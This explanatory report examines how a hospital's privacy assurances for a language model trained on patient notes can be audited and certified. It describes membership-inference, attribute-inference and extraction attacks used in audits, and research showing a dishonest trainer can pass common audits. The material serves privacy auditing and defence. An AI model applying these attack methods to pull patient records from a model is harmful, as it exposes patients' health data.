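### What each signer can check

The hospital's own statement costs the least and is the least independent. Requiring a named executive to sign it may help. In November 2026, the head of the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) asked more than 200 health service leaders for their personal assurance that their safeguards against staff snooping in medical records work (ICO, *UK health sector warned to tackle medical record snooping*, 2026). The request was not about AI, but a regulator could ask for the same assurance about a model. The regulator would then know whom to hold to account, though an executive can only repeat what the technical staff report.

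The hospital pays the HIPAA expert. HHS requires no particular degree or license, so the expert may have assessed many tables of patient data but never attacked a language model. If the expert's determination is wrong, the Office for Civil Rights would normally hold the hospital responsible. The hospital might then try to recover its losses from the expert under their contract or professional negligence law.

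An independent auditor's access determines which claims the audit can support.

- **Extraction.** Besides the interface, the auditor needs the sampled patients' real record numbers and diagnoses, which the hospital can share only under a HIPAA contract.
- **Canaries.** The auditor has to arrive before training, to flip the coins and keep the list of invented patients. Otherwise the hospital has to train a second model for the test, as Stibbe and colleagues did.
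- **Differential privacy.** The auditor needs the training code, the logs of every run and the number of notes per patient.
- **Removal of a record.** The auditor needs the lists of notes used before and after the removal, and the logs of the retraining.

Someone who can only query the model cannot confirm its epsilon, because attacks give only a lower bound. *Confidential-DPproof* (Shamsabadi, Tan and colleagues, 2024) cites an audit that found a lower bound of 1.6 for a training procedure with a theoretical upper limit of 8.

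A dishonest trainer can produce a model that passes common audits, as Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) showed in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*. An audit report should therefore list the facts the auditor checked separately from those it accepted from the hospital without checking. It should also name the organizations entitled to rely on it, because a partner hospital that did not commission the audit may have no legal claim against a careless auditor. Partner hospitals could reduce the conflict of interest by choosing and paying the auditor jointly.

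A regulator doesn't depend on a client's fee, and it can demand documents that an auditor has to request. It can also get developers to change their practices without attacking a model. *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026) reports that ten developers changed their data practices after the ICO's scrutiny. But a regulator may look at a hospital's model only after a complaint, so a lack of regulatory action is not evidence that the model is safe.

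### Release checks in UK research environments

The closest existing practice is in the UK, where trusted research environments (TREs) let approved researchers analyze health records on secure computers. Staff who did not build the model check it and anything else the researchers want to take out. They can see both the records and the model, so they have better access than most outside auditors would.

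In 2022 the GRAIMATTER research project drafted recommendations for checking trained models, after interviews with 14 British and six foreign trusted research environments found that none had a mature process for doing so. The draft recommends that staff withhold some patients' data from the researchers. Before a model leaves the environment, staff should compare its size with that of the training data, read the training code and simulate attacks to test whether the model's outputs differ between patients in the training data and those held back. If the researchers use differential privacy, staff should choose the random seed (the starting number for the program's random choices).

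The draft assumes that researchers train the model entirely on data inside the environment. It excludes models adapted from ones trained elsewhere, such as the example hospital's. The hospital could still divide the work the same way by having its privacy office hold back some patients' notes and run the tests.

SACRO-ML is a set of free software tools for these checks, described by Smith, Preen and colleagues (2022), in *Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments*. One part warns researchers when their training settings are likely to produce a model that leaks. Another attacks the finished model in three ways:

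- A likelihood-ratio test for membership compares the model's confidence in a record with that of other models trained with and without the record.
- A worst-case membership test gives the attacker the real lists of training and outside patients, then trains a classifier to tell them apart from the model's outputs.
- An attribute test hides one value in a record, such as a diagnosis, and tries every possible value to see which one makes the model most confident.

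The attribute test divides the share of training records it completes correctly by the same share for outside records. If it recovered a hidden diagnosis for 6% of training patients and 4% of outside patients, the ratio would be 1.5. Smith and colleagues count a model as leaking only if the ratio is above 1.

The worst-case test is meant to anticipate future attacks, since staff can't control what people try after release. The test is demanding, but a better classifier might still separate the patients more accurately, so the result is not a mathematical limit like epsilon.

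None of the three tests prompts a language model and searches its output for patient details. The attribute test comes close to testing the example hospital's HIV clause, but the record-number clause would need a separate extraction audit. The membership tests cover a risk that the hospital's attestation leaves out, and that risk can be serious for language models. NHS England (2024) found that RoBERTa models, close relatives of BERT, were highly vulnerable to membership inference after a single pass through patient notes.

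Practice varies between environments. HIC Services' *Guidance on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Models in our TRE*, from a Scottish environment, tells researchers that staff "may" run membership attacks. *Machine learning models in trusted research environments* describes checking models as a specialist activity with many unresolved issues. In its *AI Risk Report DARE UK*, Dementias Platform UK prefers keeping a finished model inside the environment and letting outsiders send it queries to releasing it. This denies attackers access to the weights, but the model's answers still need testing.

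### The Foresight model

Foresight is a much larger test of this system. Researchers trained it on de-identified records of about 57 million people in England, covering more than 10 billion events such as admissions, diagnoses and prescriptions. It predicts the next event in a medical history, much as a language model predicts the next word in a sentence. According to NHS England's *Foresight AI case study*, the data and the trained model always stay inside a secure environment, and the companies that supply the computers cannot access either. The page, last edited in July 2025, describes the project as paused and gives no reason.

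The campaign group medConfidential (2025) complained to the ICO about the project that month. In *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026), the group says that NHS England paused the project for breaking the rules, and that the researchers had not asked for any outputs to be checked before then. It adds that the investigation report seems not to be public. If this account is right, no one ever applied the release check to the project's outputs.

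NHS England lists de-identification, restricted access and oversight of outputs as safeguards. These limit who can attack the model but don't measure what it has memorized. Live Forever Club's *Inside Foresight* (2025), an article summary, reports that in May 2025 the team had not yet tested whether Foresight could reveal patient data.

medConfidential argues that nobody can check what patient data a very large model contains, so only research findings should leave the environment. The first part is too strong, because extraction audits and canaries can detect some memorization and differential privacy can limit it. But staff cannot read a file of weights as they would read a table, and a policy of releasing only findings would spare them a difficult judgment.

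### Certification schemes

A hospital or vendor may also offer a certificate. HITRUST, a US organization that certifies information security in health care, introduced a certification for the security of AI systems in late 2024. An outside assessor checks whether an organization has put the required controls in place, and HITRUST reviews that work before issuing the certificate.

Such a certificate can be useful evidence that the hospital protects its servers, limits access to the weights and keeps logs, all of which the attestation depends on. The certificate does not give the probability that a particular model will reveal a record number, so a partner hospital should ask whether the assessment included an extraction test and, if so, which version of the model was tested and what the result was.

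When the FTC accused the online therapy company BetterHelp of sharing users' health information with advertisers, the company responded in part by noting its recent HITRUST certification, The HIPAA Journal reported. A security certification doesn't show whether a company deliberately gave data away.

### Cryptographic proof of private training

An auditor normally has to read the code and logs to confirm that a hospital trained with differential privacy. Shamsabadi and colleagues designed a way to confirm this without showing the auditor the data or the model. Their method uses a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

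1. The hospital commits to its training data. A cryptographic commitment works like a sealed envelope: the auditor can't see inside, and the hospital can't change the contents.
2. The hospital commits to a secret random number, and the auditor then sends one of its own. The program combines the two into the seed for all the random choices in training. Neither side can choose the seed, so the hospital can't repeat the training until it gets conveniently small noise.
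3. The hospital trains the model and proves that it followed every step of DP-SGD: it formed the batches correctly, clipped each gradient, added the agreed noise and stopped after the agreed number of steps.
4. The auditor verifies the proof and calculates epsilon from the agreed settings.

Such a proof would have caught the mistake described earlier, in which a program added far too little noise, provided the two sides had agreed on a correct version of the algorithm.

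The published system shuffles the data but calculates epsilon as if the data were randomly sampled. Shamsabadi and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and say that random sampling would add negligible overhead.

The main obstacle is the computation the proof requires. Training one image classifier with such a proof took about 100 hours, and the result was 91% accurate with a certified epsilon of 0.55. It was a simple linear classifier on top of image features extracted by another network, chosen because proving the training of a complex model would take too much computation in most cases.

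By a rough calculation, proof methods would have to be millions of times faster to be practical for a language model. The proof took about three seconds per example for a classifier with 8,192 inputs. If that classifier had ten possible outputs, it had about 82,000 weights, and training on one example took roughly 500,000 arithmetic operations. Training a model with eight billion weights on a 700-token note takes about $3 \times 10^{13}$ operations, nearly 70 million times as many. If proving time grew in proportion, proving the training on one note would take more than six years, and the example hospital trains on 300,000 notes over its three passes.

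### Proof from the hardware

Some processors offer a kind of proof that requires less computation. They run a program in a protected area that the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change. The processor calculates a digital fingerprint of the program and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built in. An auditor who has reviewed the training code can compare its fingerprint with the signed one to confirm that this code produced the model. The signed report, also called an attestation, shows what the machine ran but not whether the model leaks patient records.

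The method is feasible for language models because the processor runs the training code directly instead of proving every operation mathematically. Even if the protection made the hospital's seven-hour fine-tuning run 50% longer, it would finish in under eleven hours.

In exchange, the auditor has to trust the manufacturer and trust that its keys are secret. Researchers with physical access to servers have extracted such keys, and a hospital that trains on its own machines has that access. Training in an outside data center would reduce this concern. The fingerprint also matches even if the code is wrong, so a program with a privacy bug would still get a genuine signature.

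### What neither proof can establish

Both methods take the training data as given. Luck and colleagues point out that the trainer chooses the data used in a proof of private training, and Shamsabadi and colleagues say that their method does not rule out sharing information between records before the commitment.

For patient records, an innocent filing error could have the same effect. Suppose the hospital registered one patient twice, and both files contain the same six-digit insurance number. The program would treat the files as two patients and protect each separately. With the Gaussian DP parameter of 0.76 from the hospital's earlier statement, the chance that 1,000 answers reveal a number found in only one file is at most 1%. If the number is in both files, the parameter doubles to 1.52 and the limit rises to about 5.8%. A cryptographic proof and a hardware signature would both still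 be valid.

Only someone with access to the hospital's registration records can find duplicate files and misfiled notes. An auditor could check for them in the records of 300 patients drawn at random. If all 300 were correct, the auditor could be 95% confident, by the rule of three, that no more than 1% of patients were wrongly grouped, or about 100 of the 10,000.

### Penalties for false assurances

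US authorities have already acted against health companies over false assurances. In 2023 the FTC brought cases against GoodRx, which offers drug discounts and telehealth services, and BetterHelp, accusing both of sharing users' health information with advertising companies after promising to keep it private. Both had also displayed seals that suggested compliance with HIPAA.

BetterHelp had not undergone any HIPAA review or outside accreditation, according to Frier Levitt's *FTC Orders Virtual Mental Health Platform to Pay $7.8 Million*. It removed the seal in December 2020, after the FTC formally demanded information, according to the law firm Choate. The $7.8 million paid for partial refunds to customers. The FTC says its final order also requires BetterHelp to set up a privacy program and tell the companies that received the data to delete it. GoodRx agreed to a $1.5 million civil penalty.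 The seals were only part of each case, so these amounts don't show what a false seal alone would cost.

The closest case to a no-leak attestation concerned a claim about accuracy. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarizes patients' charts for hospitals, advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000. The Texas Attorney General found that its figures were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals. In a September 2024 settlement, Pieces agreed to disclose its products' accuracy correctly and to make sure hospital staff understand how far to rely on them. Pieces denied wrongdoing and stood by its error rate. Healthcare Dive reported that the settlement was an assurance of voluntary compliance and included no financial penalty.

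By the rule of three, a company would need about 300,000 independent outputs without a severe error to support a rate below one per 100,000. The example hospital could easily make a similar mistake by advertising "fewer than one leak per 100,000 answers" because its audit of 300 patients, with 1,000 queries each, produced 300,000 answers and no leaks. Answers about the same patient are not independent, and the audit could not rule out that 1% of patients have their record numbers revealed in every answer about them, which would be one leak per 100 answers.

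The main issue in these cases was the difference between what a company said and what it could support. A hospital therefore takes less legal risk with a narrow statement that describes the test and its limits than with a "privacy certified" badge.

### When an attestation lapses

The hospital's attestation expires at the end of 2027, but several events could make its evidence out of date before then.

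| Change | Extraction audit | Patient-level DP guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on the same patients | Repeat on the new version | Recalculate for all versions together |
| Interface begins to return token probabilities | Repeat with that access | Epsilon is unchanged |
| Higher query limit | Repeat at the new limit | Epsilon is unchanged, but the chance of a correct guess rises |
| Hospital publishes the weights | Repeat with full access | Epsilon is unchanged |
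| Researchers publish a stronger attack | Repeat with the new attack | Epsilon is unchanged, unless the attack exposes an error in the training |

Canary results go out of date in the same way as the results of an extraction audit. A differential privacy guarantee still holds against new attacks, but retraining weakens it. If versions 1.0 and 1.1 each have a Gaussian DP parameter of 0.76, the combined parameter for someone with access to both is about 1.07. The upper limit on the chance of revealing a record number in 1,000 answers then rises from 1% to 2.2%.

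A stronger attack is the hardest of these events to define, since researchers constantly publish new attacks. The attestation could require a named person to review them every three months and rerun the audit with any that extract clearly more data from a comparable model than the original attack did. Otherwise, the hospital could dismiss each new paper as irrelevant to its own system.

### Monitoring and withdrawal

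The record-number clause holds only if the hospital enforces its limit of 1,000 queries per patient. Ten partner hospitals with separate limits could send 10,000 queries about one person. If each answer has a 1 in 100,000 chance of revealing that person's record number, the overall chance would be 9.5% instead of 1%. The hospital therefore has to count queries about each patient across all its partners, using the name and date of birth in each prompt to recognize the patient.

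The system can compare every answer with the list of real record numbers before the user sees it. The 10,000 patients' record numbers make up 1% of all six-digit numbers, so about one in every hundred numbers that the model made up at random would match a real patient's. The system could block every match, but its alerts to staff should prioritize numbers that belong to the patient named in the query.

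Query logs can reveal misuse by insiders. The ICO received more than 300 reports of unauthorized access to records from health organizations in the first ten months or so of 2026, some involving staff who looked up people they knew. An employee of a partner hospital could do the same by querying the model with a name and an appointment date. The hospital should look for queries about patients whom the partner is not treating. The logs will also contain PHI, so they need the same protection as the notes.

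Doctors also need a simple way to report an answer that contains an unfamiliar name or diagnosis, so the hospital can begin a HIPAA breach assessment.

The contract with each partner should state what happens after the hospital confirms a disclosure of patient records. The hospital could promise to suspend the interface within 24 hours, notify every partner that relied on the attestation, and keep the model offline until a new audit supports a new statement. If partners have received copies of the weights, the contract should require them to delete those copies and confirm it in writing, and the hospital needs a register of who holds them. None of these terms works for weights that anyone can download, so an attestation for published weights has to remain true against attacks that appear years after the hospital signed it.
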